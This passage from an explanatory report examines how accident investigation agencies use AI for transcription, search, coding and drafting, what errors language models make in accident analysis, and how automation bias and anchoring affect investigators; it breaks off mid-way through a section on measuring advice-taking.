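# Human oversight of AI-generated accident reports: automation bias and over-reliance in safety investigations

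## How a safety investigation reaches its findings, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI-generated accident reports means that investigators and their agencies check the work when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced part of a report. The reports come from safety investigations, which examine an accident or incident to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability. Agencies in several countries now use AI to transcribe recordings or search old reports, and at least one uses it to summarise and draft documents. Investigators may accept an AI system's output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. How much harm this does depends on the stage of the investigation at which it happens.

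### From evidence to publication

Aviation has a common procedure worldwide, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. ICAO's council adopted the first version in 1951. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) contains both Standards and Recommended Practices. A country that cannot comply with a Standard must notify ICAO, while countries agree to try to follow the Recommended Practices. The country where the accident happened opens the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft have the right to take part. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one as soon as possible or within 12 months, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Investigators who miss the 12-month deadline must publish an interim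 statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to Ryan's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026).

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which covers aviation, rail and shipping, has published its method in some detail. Investigators first collect evidence by mapping the wreckage, downloading the recorders, interviewing witnesses, and gathering maintenance records, training files, weather observations and data on similar accidents. This stage alone can take many weeks, the bureau told Australian Aviation (*‘We have to get it right’*, 2025). They then establish the sequence of events, test components and compare sources, sometimes going back for more evidence because what they have can be vague, incomplete or contradictory. Once the team has worked through the evidence on a topic, it develops hypotheses about what contributed to the accident.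 It tests each hypothesis for "existence and influence" (roughly, whether the condition was present and whether it made a difference) and weighs the evidence for and against.

The team next presents its case to ATSB managers in a "safety factor review", where everyone present must reach consensus on the findings. A finding is a statement in the report that the investigators consider established by the evidence. No one starts writing the safety analysis, the part of the report that shows how the evidence justifies the findings, until they have agreed on all of them.

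At the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), internal reviewers check the draft against the evidence and the agreed findings. The draft then goes to "directly involved parties", the people and organisations outside the bureau with direct knowledge of the circumstances. They have between five and 28 working days to correct factual errors and submit evidence. The draft is confidential, and leaking it may be a criminal offence. Management and then the ATSB's commissioners approve the final text before publication. In aviation, foreign governments may also comment on a draft. Jordan's Civil Aviation Regulatory Commission, for example, has its investigators send the draft to every state that participated in the investigation.

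In practice the stages overlap. In July 2026, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau told a court that it was already drawing conclusions about the Air India Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people at Ahmedabad in June 2025, while still waiting for the analysis of data read out from an engine monitoring unit in late May. Its investigators had a cockpit transcript and had interviewed pilots, technical staff, controllers and weather officials. They expected to have a draft around October for the participating countries to comment on, according to Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). Ryan reported that by mid-November nobody had confirmed a publication date.

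Rail and marine inquiries follow much the same steps, though agencies have more discretion over which accidents to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. Its remit in other modes is narrower, and NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists accidents to passenger trains, freight accidents with deaths or significant damage, major marine casualties and selected highway crashes. Britain keeps its rail investigators separate from both the regulator and the industry. In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the chief inspector says this structure has "a little bit of inbuilt conflict". The flowchart *Investigation Process* shows that in New Zealand, commissioners approve the draft before interested parties see it and approve the report again afterwards.

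Workplace accidents are the exception. Employers often investigate their own, and a labour inspectorate may investigate the same event with a view to prosecution or a fine. These inquiries may have neither the no-blame rule nor the round of outside comment, so fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

### Facts, inferences and findings

NTSB staff heard a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit recording from UPS flight 2976, a cargo aircraft that crashed after take-off from Louisville in November 2025. The ringing began just after the aircraft rotated for take-off, and staff could not identify it, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). The presence of the sound is a fact that anybody with access to the recording can check. Any explanation of its origin is an inference, a conclusion drawn from the facts that may be wrong.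 A finding would go further, for example by stating that a particular part failed, made the noise and contributed to the crash. Investigators can include a finding in a report only if the factual material is of "sufficient weight" to support it, according to ATSB's *Purpose of safety investigations*.

Evidence and inference are easy to confuse in a report because both are written as plain statements. Early in the Air India inquiry, US officials judged that the two pilots' dialogue supported the view that the captain had cut the fuel to the engines. India's investigators replied that it was too early for definite conclusions. The dialogue is evidence, and any conclusion about which pilot cut the fuel, if either did, is an inference from it. Even a transcript contains inferences, because someone had to decide what a muffled word was and who said it.

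Agencies also sort their findings differently. The ATSB divides them into contributing factors (events or conditions that made the accident more likely or worse), other factors that increased risk, and other findings. The NTSB states a "probable cause".

A wrong finding does its damage mostly through the recommendations that follow from it. The NTSB cannot regulate or punish anyone, so it relies on persuading others to act on its recommendations. It has issued 15,682 of them since its creation in 1967, all derived from the findings of its investigations. In January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug in flight near Portland. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* recounts that the board determined four bolts meant to secure the plug were already missing when Alaska Airlines received the aircraft, and that it wrote its recommendations to prevent another such lapse in manufacturing. If investigators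 had instead blamed careless maintenance at the airline, the recommendations would have gone to the airline, which might well have carried them out. The weakness at the factory would have remained, and the published report would have drawn attention away from it.

Recipients sometimes act on recommendations quickly, too. After the midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations on the airspace in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The full investigation did not end until early 2026.

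When an investigation ends, the state that ran it sends ICAO a coded record of the flight phase, the category of occurrence and the types of event, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Later investigators look up earlier cases, so they can end up using a mistaken cause as a precedent.

### The points of entry for AI

Transcription is the best documented use of AI in safety investigations. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has built a proof-of-concept tool that processes cockpit audio on a secure, isolated server. AIN's *UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch Warns of EV Battery Hazards in Review* reports that early results suggest the tool cuts the time needed for a fully verified transcript by about 50%, depending on the quality of the recording. AIN, a trade magazine, took the figure from the AAIB's safety review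 for 2025, which AAIB (2026) confirms has an article on AI in investigations. The figure measures staff time, including the time people still spend verifying the transcripts, and does not show whether the verified transcripts are as accurate as those made without the tool.

In November 2026, Warren Randolph, the NTSB's chief data officer and acting head of aviation safety, said that the board similarly uses an aviation-focused language model for transcription and that its scientists validate the result (AIN, *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety*, 2026). He described the board's use of AI as early-stage, but an earlier NTSB compliance plan had declared no reportable AI uses. Closed systems matter for this work because US law forbids the board to release cockpit audio. In May 2026 the board temporarily took its public dockets offline after outsiders reconstructed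 the sound from flight 2976 using published images of the sound's frequencies. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools.

Interviews are only slightly less sensitive than cockpit recordings. The ATSB uses AI to transcribe interviews, according to its *AI transparency statement* (2025, last updated May 2026). New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) has been developing tools for the same job.

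TAIC also uses AI for search. Its system retrieves material from more than 500 inquiry reports going back to 2000, according to *AI and Accident Investigation*, a slide presentation that its chief commissioner, Clarke, gave to fellow investigators. Clarke's sample questions include whether current safety issues resemble those of the previous five years or whether different ones are emerging, and how they compare with the ATSB's findings over the past ten years. Answering these questions requires analysis as well as retrieval, so anyone who relies on the answers is also relying on how the system determines which issues are similar. The ATSB also runs search tools and chatbots over its internal repositories. An NTSB official told Federal News Network that AI would suit the tagging of digitised historical records, but he was describing market research, not a working system.

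AI summaries usually come from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The ATSB includes summarising among its uses of AI. For a meeting note, summarising is probably clerical work. But an investigator who reads a summary instead of thirty interview transcripts cannot tell from it what the system left out.

Coding means assigning an accident to categories, either ICAO's or those of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers human and organisational factors. An AI system can propose the codes. The nearest documented practice is at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which have been using AI to process incident reports and detect safety trends (Dubois, *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis*). Both agencies are regulators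 that process reports in bulk, so one misread report among thousands may barely affect a trend. The same error in the investigation of a single accident could determine the findings.

In the later stages of an investigation, fewer uses of AI are documented and more are only proposed. *The Challenges of Integrating AI in Aviation Incident-Accident Investigations* (Ziakkas and Henneberry, 2025), a Purdue University conference paper based on a review of 61 articles, suggests that AI could run many variations of an accident scenario to test hypotheses about its cause, and that text-generating systems could assemble the findings into a report. Clarke's general survey of the technology also includes systems that predict likely causes and draft reports, but the only uses he describes at TAIC itself are document search and interview transcription. The ATSB rules out AI for decisions and findings.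 The NTSB's compliance plan lists "influence on accident investigation conclusions" among its criteria for assessing a proposed AI use (NTSB, 2025), but this is not evidence that a tool with such influence is in service.

Drafting is hard to classify because an AI draft can be any text that an AI system produces for a report and a person then reviews, from a summary of evidence to a proposed finding. The ATSB lists "summarising and drafting documents" under productivity, alongside emails and meeting notes, and doesn't separate office papers from parts of an investigation report. Drafting is easy enough to distinguish from deciding once the findings exist, but much harder before then. An LLM can write a fluent safety analysis in the first week from whatever evidence is available, and an agency that allowed this would have a written argument before its investigators had agreed on their conclusions.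 This would reverse the order of work that the ATSB follows without formally breaking any rule about who makes the findings.

### Late reports and short staff

A tool that writes reports is appealing because a large share of airline accident investigations have produced no final report. Of 268 airline accidents between 2018 and 2023 that met the criteria of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, only 140 (52%) had completed investigations, according to a count submitted to ICAO in 2025. Ryan also cites two other counts. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, but for only 41% of the fatal ones. IATA's own report of March 2026 gives a completion rate of 63% for 2019 to 2023. These counts use different datasets and periods, so the range from 52% to 63% is not evidence of progress. Safety advocates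 complain that agencies publish too few reports to generate the recommendations that could make flying safer (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026).

The NTSB is one agency under pressure. Its staff fell from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 at the end of September 2025 because of retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and it expected to lose more. The agency receives over 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones each year. Its aviation office had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff for 133 positions in the 2025 fiscal year. Yet the board adopted 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before. AI drafting is unlikely to explain the rise, because the NTSB was still writing its agency-wide AI policy in September 2025.

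Most investigation reports are also much shorter than those that follow an airline disaster. Of the 198 final reports the AAIB published in 2025, 133 came from "record only" investigations, 49 from investigations by correspondence, and 16 from field investigations. A drafting tool would save the most effort per page on short, repetitive reports about familiar kinds of accident, which a busy reviewer also has the least reason to read closely.

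Faster drafting would probably not do much for the overdue reports. The Indian investigators already had the engine data and were waiting for its analysis, for what their filing called "external dependencies", and after that for other governments' comments. A drafting tool would not shorten any of these waits. The backlog figures count late reports without separating the time investigators spent writing from the time they spent waiting, so an agency cannot tell from them whether a drafting tool would help.

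### Automation bias and related errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. An investigator shows it when she reads an AI summary of the maintenance file, finds it sensible, and never opens the file.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is accepting a wrong output despite available contrary evidence. For example, an investigator signs an AI draft that attributes a collapsed landing gear to a hard landing, although the recorder data in the same folder show a normal touchdown. An omission error is failing to notice something because the machine did not point it out, as when a tool flags three irregular logbook entries and the investigator misses a fourth that it did not flag. In an accident report, omission errors are probably harder to catch afterwards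 because the text contains no false statement for a reviewer to question.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its known error rate warrants, usually after a run of correct outputs. For example, an investigator stops playing back the audio after twenty error-free AI transcripts, even though he knows the tool sometimes garbles a passage.

Over-reliance is relying on a system when one's own judgement or further checking would have given a better result. A metallurgist who would have recognised a fatigue crack from the photographs, but accepts the system's finding of sudden overload, has over-relied on it. Because the term depends on the result, a person who lazily follows a machine and gets the right answer shows automation bias but not over-reliance.

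Clarke lists over-reliance as a risk, and Ziakkas and Henneberry warn that investigators may treat a machine's analysis as infallible. These warnings come from people who know the work, but neither source measured how often it happens. No known experiment has tested accident investigators working with AI drafts. The experimental evidence comes from pilots in simulators, clinicians reading cases and people reviewing text, and in most of those studies the experimenter knew the right answer and could count the errors. An accident investigation has no known right answer to check against, so if an investigator adopts a machine's wrong hypothesis and the reviewers accept it, the mistake may show only when a similar accident happens.

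## What AI systems get wrong in accident analysis and drafting

Some errors in an AI draft are much easier for a reviewer to catch than others. A reviewer can spot a made-up part number by checking the parts catalogue. A cause that the evidence suggests but does not establish can pass every such check, because all the facts around it may be correct. Researchers have scored AI systems on parts of an investigator's work, such as assigning codes, linking causes and proposing hypotheses, mostly using cases that human investigators had already closed. They tested the systems without human reviewers, so the scores describe the AI's output before review, not how many of its errors a reviewer would catch.

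### Invented details and misheard words

LLMs sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute them to the way developers train and grade the models. Tests can give credit for a guess but none for admitting uncertainty, so the training favours guessing. Accident files have many gaps where a model could guess.

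In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 reanalyse British Airways flight 5390, whose cockpit windscreen blew out in 1990. The chatbot gave a part number that did not match the one in the official report by Britain's AAIB. Accurate part numbers are especially important in a report on this accident because maintenance staff had fitted the windscreen with bolts of the wrong size.

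Software can catch some invented content, such as the codes models sometimes return that aren't on the HFACS coding scheme's fixed list. Liu (2025), in *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation*, a doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, left Qwen-turbo and Llama-3-8B out of the main comparison partly because they repeatedly invented codes. GPT-3.5-turbo instead answered yes to every question. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tried to reduce invented codes in a small Llama 3.1 model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They deducted a quarter of a point for each invented code. The deductions reached 1.4 points early in training and later settled at 0.2 to 0.4, which is still roughly one invented code per answer.

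An agency could remove invented codes by checking them against the official list. There is no such list for witness remarks or logbook entries, so someone has to check the original sources to find invented ones, which is easier if the draft links each statement to its evidence.

Transcription errors are harder to notice because they usually produce an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence. If a system writes "I have it" where the co-pilot said "you have it", the transcript shows the wrong pilot in control of the aircraft but still reads naturally. People fear this error, but none of the tests described here used audio, so none measured it. Anyone with the recording can check what was said, but a colleague who reads only a summary of the transcript has no reason to ask for the recording.

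### Evidence that drops out

In 2025, Ahmadi's team tested their trained model on about 100 narratives of accidents in general aviation (non-airline flying, much of it private) from the NTSB's database. They compared its HFACS codes with the codes that people had assigned. The model produced exactly the right set of codes for 18% of the narratives, against 12% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 7% for GPT-5-mini. The team also reports a "partial match" of 88%, but this counts any narrative with at least one correct code, however many others are missing or wrong.

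Recall and precision are more useful figures for a reviewer. The trained model found 69% of the codes that the human coders had assigned (recall), and 52% of the codes it proposed were right (precision). When rare categories counted as much as common ones, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.30, compared with 0.37 for each of the two commercial models. The trained model had its advantage in the common categories, where an experienced investigator probably needs the least help.

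Liu gave GPT-4o a similar task using 835 general aviation accidents. The model received only witness narratives, mostly the pilots' own accounts, and answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pilot had made an error of skill or whether the weather had impaired the pilot's performance. Liu's best set of instructions took the model through the questions one at a time. With these instructions, GPT-4o found an average of 75% of the factors in the answer key, with a precision of 46%, excluding the rare category of deliberate rule-breaking. In that category it found fewer than one case in five. Liu suggests that pilots are reluctant to report their own rule-breaking. If so, the narratives lacked the evidence, and an investigator would have to get it from the flight recorder or another interview.

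Liu also gave 100 of the narratives to human experts, and GPT-4o's average F1 score was marginally higher than theirs. The model did slightly better on unsafe acts and environmental conditions and slightly worse on the pilot's condition, planning and training. This is a strength, though the experts had to work from a single account of each accident, which investigators would not choose to do.

LLMs can also recover evidence that people missed. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier study in which an LLM-based system reviewed 500 road crash narratives in seven minutes, while human experts needed 25 hours on average. The system identified unreported factors, such as alcohol, with 96% accuracy. An agency with a large archive and few staff would find that attractive and could have people check the flagged cases, but those reviewers would not see the cases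 the system failed to flag.

The analysis of flight 5390 contains a different sort of omission. Fowler's team used STAMP/CAST, a method that treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should have kept a system safe. An analyst draws the organisations and people involved as a hierarchy and asks why each level of control failed. ChatGPT left air traffic control out of the hierarchy. On a later attempt it put air traffic control below the flight crew, as if the pilots supervised the controllers. Anybody who knows aviation would spot that mistake immediately, but it is easy to overlook that air traffic control is missing.

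All of these tests had an answer key or an official report to show what was missing. Their scores do not measure how often an LLM leaves a vital remark out of an interview summary, which the reviewer must check without a key.

### Causes that the evidence does not establish

A draft can include all the right facts and still connect them wrongly. In his second experiment, Liu removed the investigators' inferences from narratives of 406 accidents, then had models reconstruct the accidents as diagrams. Boxes showed the events and factors, and arrows showed the causal links between them, so the two abilities could be measured separately. With a plain prompt, Grok-3-beta found 86% of the boxes in the human-made diagrams but only 63% of the arrows. Liu's step-by-step procedure raised these figures to 91% and 75%.

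The model also drew arrows that the human annotators had not. Liu's published scores imply a precision of about 68%, so these made up roughly a third of the model's arrows. Some may have been reasonable intermediate steps. But the links matter most in a safety investigation, because calling something a contributing factor means claiming that an arrow runs from it to the accident.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested whether models can recognize when a case is ready to close, using cases that included aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reference cause in 84% of cases. But 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested, and it named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. A much smaller model without special training overstated the evidence in 97% of its answers.

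One case shows how tempting it is to accept a cause because it fits the accident. A small aircraft failed to climb on two attempts, and on the third it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found one weak cylinder, which would explain why the aircraft didn't climb. But the test was run without oversight, and the maintenance records were unavailable. An investigator who required proof of "existence and influence", as the ATSB does, would have trouble showing that the cylinder was weak before the crash, let alone that it kept the aircraft from climbing.

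If the 84% and the 91% cover the same set of answers, at least three-quarters of the answers named the right cause but overstated the evidence for it. A reviewer who asks only whether the cause is plausible would pass nearly all of them, and would usually be right about the cause. The harm would come in the remaining cases, where the same confident wording accompanies a wrong cause or one that nobody can establish.

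Recent models are rather good at proposing causes. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 988 cases from six fields, including safety investigation. Fifteen models received finished documents with the conclusions removed and were asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Another LLM compared these hypotheses and those from the original reports in pairs, without knowing the source of either, and the comparisons produced chess-style ratings. On the safety cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,722, ahead of the original reports at 1,674 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,668. The weakest model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 1,262.

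This comparison slightly favors the models because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, final reports often omit hypotheses that people considered along the way. The models were therefore compared only with the hypotheses that were written down. Human specialists also checked the cases in biomedicine, finance and social science, but not in safety investigation. Still, a system that can suggest several testable explanations from a bare set of facts could help a small team, though its suggestions may also narrow the team's own search.

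The two 2026 tests used different models and cases, so their results can't be combined into one score. They do suggest that an LLM is better at identifying what investigators should look into than at judging whether they have enough evidence. An overstated hypothesis wastes some of the team's time if it is on a list of things to test, but in a draft finding it can lead investigators to address a recommendation to the wrong organisation.

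### Too much pilot, too little organisation

Investigators have long worried about accident reports that look no further than the people most directly involved. ChatGPT's first answer about flight 5390 had this problem, covering only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. Its answer came closer to the researchers' own analysis after they asked about the airline's quality control and the civil aviation authority. A reviewer who did not already know that these mattered would have had less reason to ask about them.

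Even when asked for organisational factors, an AI system may produce ones too general to use. Fowler's team also requested an Accimap, a diagram that traces an accident through every level from the front line up to government. The output listed "economic policies, weak regulations, and organizational decisions" as causes, and Fowler and colleagues accepted it without correction. That description would fit almost any maintenance accident. To turn it into a finding, an investigator would need to know which decision was involved, who made it, and how it affected the bolts.

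Sometimes researchers build in the emphasis on the front line. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs recorder data from 704 Airbus A320 flights, 282 of which had ended in a hard landing. The best versions distinguished hard landings from normal ones with 82% accuracy. The one using a DeepSeek model was right about 86% of the landings it called hard, but it missed more than a third of the hard landings. This accuracy matters little to an investigator, who already knows from the recorder that the landing was hard and wants to know why.

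The researchers examined the LLM's explanation of one flight in detail. The LLM concluded that the pilot had probably raised the nose too late and then too abruptly, and it treated the wind as a secondary factor although the crosswind was stronger than on most flights. The recorder curves do support a late correction. But the prompt instructed the system to relate anomalies in the data directly to pilot operations and aerodynamics, and the data contained no rosters, training records or airline procedures. The system therefore could not have discovered whether the airline was scheduling tired crews or teaching the manoeuvre badly. Xu and colleagues also found that three different LLMs agreed on the main factors, but this is weak confirmation because all three received the same kind of prompt and hints from the same separate statistical model.

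Liu's study provides one measurement of AI putting too much blame on the pilot. When GPT-4o was asked about lapses in mental awareness, such as inattention, only 21% of its positive answers matched the answer key, even with the best instructions. Liu noticed that the model tended to attribute unsafe acts to inattention. This is an easy explanation because inattention fits nearly any mistake and leaves no physical trace that could contradict it.

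The concern that AI systems neglect organisational factors remains mostly untested. HFACS has four layers, and both HFACS tests used only the lower two, unsafe acts and their preconditions, leaving out supervision and organisational influences. Liu's causal diagrams have no organisational category either. The researchers' reason is that private flights rarely have an organisation behind them. That is reasonable for private flying, but it also means the scores should not be applied to an airline, a railway or a chemical plant, where an investigation may depend on the omitted layers.

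### Recall, copying and old models

The AAIB published its report on flight 5390 in 1992, and a television documentary later retold the story. An LLM trained on internet text may well have absorbed the official explanation, which researchers call training-data contamination. When such a model names the correct cause, nobody can tell whether it inferred it or reproduced the official explanation. Fowler's team acknowledge that accuracy varies with how much publicity an accident has had, and that no doubt remained about the causes of this one. A new accident has no official report for the model to reproduce, so results from famous cases probably overstate how well the systems would perform in an open investigation.

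Models may have seen even obscure accidents in training, because the NTSB publishes its records. Liu removed the investigators' inferences from the text given to the models, but this doesn't remove what the models had already learned in training. Zhong's team reduced the risk by setting date limits for their source documents and excluding later material from the searches that helped to build each case. The cleanest test would be to record a model's answer while an investigation is still open and compare it with the final report a year or two later, but developers would have replaced the model by then.

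Liu's diagram experiment may have a more direct leak. The formal description of the procedure lists the NTSB's findings and sequence of events among the model's inputs, and annotators used the same two records to build the answer key. Liu's worked example shows the model receiving only a narrative, so it isn't clear what the models received in the actual runs. If they received the findings, the 91% for boxes partly measures copying.

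Agreement with past human codes is also a doubtful measure because the codes reflect any habits the original investigators had. Liu built the answer key for the HFACS test from NTSB findings, which two human factors experts recoded, and Ahmadi's team then used the same dataset. If investigators often wrote "failed to maintain control" and seldom looked into how the pilot had slept, a model that repeats the habit would get a perfect score, while a model that correctly picks up signs of fatigue would lose points for precision. Ahmadi's team also rewarded agreement with these codes during training.

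Liu's worked example includes a small instance of this. A pilot diverted because of strong wind, drifted off line just before touchdown, tried to go around with too little right rudder, and ran off the runway into a taxiway sign. The answer key lists a training deficiency as a cause of his poor control, but the narrative printed with the example doesn't mention his training. A system working from that narrative could score full marks only by guessing. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* would count that guess as an overstatement if the system presented it as established.

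The age of the models is a further reason for caution, because results from older models may make current systems look worse than they are. Fowler's team used ChatGPT 3.5 for a 2025 paper, and Xu's team were still using GPT-3.5 for one of their versions in 2026. In Liu's tests, which used the same procedure and the same accidents for each model, GPT-3.5-turbo recovered 27% of the arrows and Grok-3-beta 80%, after an adjustment for the boxes that each model missed. A misplaced air traffic controller in an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 is therefore poor evidence of what an agency would get from a system it bought today. Old technology doesn't explain the high rate of overstatement in the same way, because those scores are from October 2026 and a recent model.

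## How a suggested cause narrows the search for others

An LLM can propose a plausible cause from the first few documents in an accident file, often stating it more confidently than the evidence justifies. Anchoring and confirmation bias then partly shape what the investigators do next. Anchoring is the pull of a first suggested answer on later judgement, and confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits an existing belief. A colleague's hunch can trigger both, but an AI system can suggest a cause on the first evening, before anyone on the team has had time to form a hunch.

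### An invented ferry accident

In an invented example, a harbour ferry comes in too fast, hits the pier and injures eleven passengers. That evening the investigators give an LLM the few documents they have: the master's short statement, a phone log showing that he took a call about a minute before the impact, and a rough transcript of the bridge recording. The LLM's suggested cause is that the call distracted the master and he slowed the engines too late.

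This suggestion is reasonable, and it is the first anyone has made. By the next morning it has shaped the investigators' task list. They request the full phone records, the company's rules on phones and the master's disciplinary file, but nobody requests the memory of the unit that transfers engine control from the centre of the bridge to the side, where the master stood to dock. The ferry returns to service after nine days, and the unit overwrites its log.

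On the recording, the master says "come on, come on" six seconds before the impact. An investigator who expects distraction takes this to mean that he looked up too late, but one who suspected the controls would think he was pulling a lever that had no effect.

Then a deckhand confirms the phone call, and the account is complete enough to write up. The investigators have other cases waiting, so they stop there. But control had never transferred to the lever at the side of the bridge, so the lever did not work. Their report attributes the accident to distraction and makes a recommendation about phones, while four other ferries keep the same control unit. A reviewer who checks the report against the file will find that the call took place, that the company had a rule against it and that the engines slowed late.

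The team saw the LLM's suggestion first. It determined which evidence they looked for, influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous remark, and gave them a reason to stop searching. Experiments support some of these steps much better than others.

### Investigators with a prior suspicion

Bunn (2020) points out in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right* that industrial investigators routinely ask how human weaknesses contributed to an accident but have given less attention to their own. One of the few experiments on these investigators is in MacLean's doctoral dissertation at the University of Victoria, *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (2010). MacLean gave 39 professional investigators, who averaged about 13 investigations a year, a mock accident for which a worker and a tyre might both have been responsible. The experiment involved no AI. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) later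 published a journal article with the same subtitle, *Investigating Industrial Investigation*.

Each investigator first read two safety reports, one neutral and one unfavourable. For some the unfavourable report was about the worker, and for others it was about the tyre. In a warm-up exercise, they then had to explain how that worker or that tyre could have caused an accident. Next they read a summary of the main accident and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. They then received two new pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tyre, and divided the cause again. MacLean had balanced the evidence, so an investigator who ignored the safety reports should have blamed the worker and the tyre equally.

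The investigators who had read the bad report on the worker blamed him more than the tyre from the start. Those who had read the bad report on the tyre did not blame either one significantly more than the other. MacLean attributes this to an existing tendency to blame people, which the bad report on the worker reinforced and the one on the tyre offset. Over the whole experiment, the investigators assigned 45% of the cause to the worker and 30% to the tyre.

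The new evidence did little to weaken the investigators' original views. They rated how well each piece supported those views on a nine-point scale, where 5 was neutral and 7 supportive. Both pieces averaged just over 6, whichever safety report the investigators had read. This resembles what happened to the master's words on the ferry recording. The ratings don't quite prove that the investigators distorted the evidence, though, because many of them had blamed both the worker and the tyre to some degree, so each piece did partly fit their view.

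MacLean found much less evidence that a suspicion affects what investigators look for. The investigators asked for more information about the worker (35% of requests) almost as often as about the tyre (34%), and most of the other requests concerned other factors. The effect of the safety reports had also faded by the end. After seeing the new evidence, the investigators overall attributed 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre, with no significant difference between those who had read different reports. MacLean suggests that a better test would let people choose from many separate pieces of evidence. Dividing 100% among three headings is a crude measure, and it would not have shown that the ferry investigators forgot the control unit.

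Some of the investigators also received a short lesson on "tunnel vision", the legal name for confirmation bias in an investigation. The lesson seems to have helped. Among those who had read the unfavourable report about the worker, untrained investigators blamed him far more than the tyre, while trained investigators did not blame either significantly more than the other. Trained investigators attributed about a third of the cause to other factors, compared with 19% for the rest, and they asked for more information. But only six people had both read the unfavourable report and received the lesson, so this is weak evidence for a training programme.

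The way the lesson works may also limit its use with AI. Trained investigators did not list significantly more possible causes than untrained ones. In a parallel experiment with about 150 students, the lesson reduced bias in those who had read an unfavourable report about the worker, but those who had read one about the tyre overcorrected and blamed the worker more. They seem to have adjusted their answer against the suspicion they had noticed, without examining the alternatives more closely. An investigator who has heard that LLMs are biased towards crew error might likewise overcorrect and clear a careless crew.

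An AI-generated hypothesis might influence investigators more or less than the bad safety report did in MacLean's study. MacLean's investigators had to argue for the suspicion in their own words, which probably fixed it in their minds more firmly than reading it would have. But an LLM's hypothesis is about the accident itself and includes reasons taken from the file, so it could be harder to set aside than a report on somebody's past conduct.

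Experience may not protect investigators much against bias. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, combined the results of several experiments and found that professionals had a stronger tendency than students to blame a person. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were objective. In Liu's tests, GPT-4o similarly attributed unsafe acts to inattention too readily. If an investigator and an LLM both attribute an accident to human error, they may therefore share a bias, and the investigator is likely to take their agreement as confirmation.

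### Experts with a computer's suggestion

Aviation researchers worried about computer suggestions long before LLMs. Planning software in the early 1990s relied on an incomplete model of the world, so it was "brittle" and could fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. One proposed remedy was a "cooperative" system that would work with the user instead of just producing an answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) evaluated such a system in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. A companion report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an experiment with 27 airline dispatchers that repeated an earlier one with 30 pilots. The researchers wanted to know when a computer-generated flight plan changes a person's own planning, for better or worse, and how it changes the person's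 thinking.

Replanning a route resembles an investigation more than most laboratory tasks do, because the planner has to decide what to look at and which alternatives to try. A planner who starts from the computer's route may never consider a different one, just as the ferry investigators never considered the controls. But a pilot soon flies into the weather that the plan overlooked, whereas an investigator may not learn that a cause was wrong until another accident years later.

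In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI system's estimates moved those of experts. They asked 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The specialists first did this without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with the AI's estimates, which were accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many of the others. In each round they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

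A standard way to measure the pull of advice is to divide the change in a person's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

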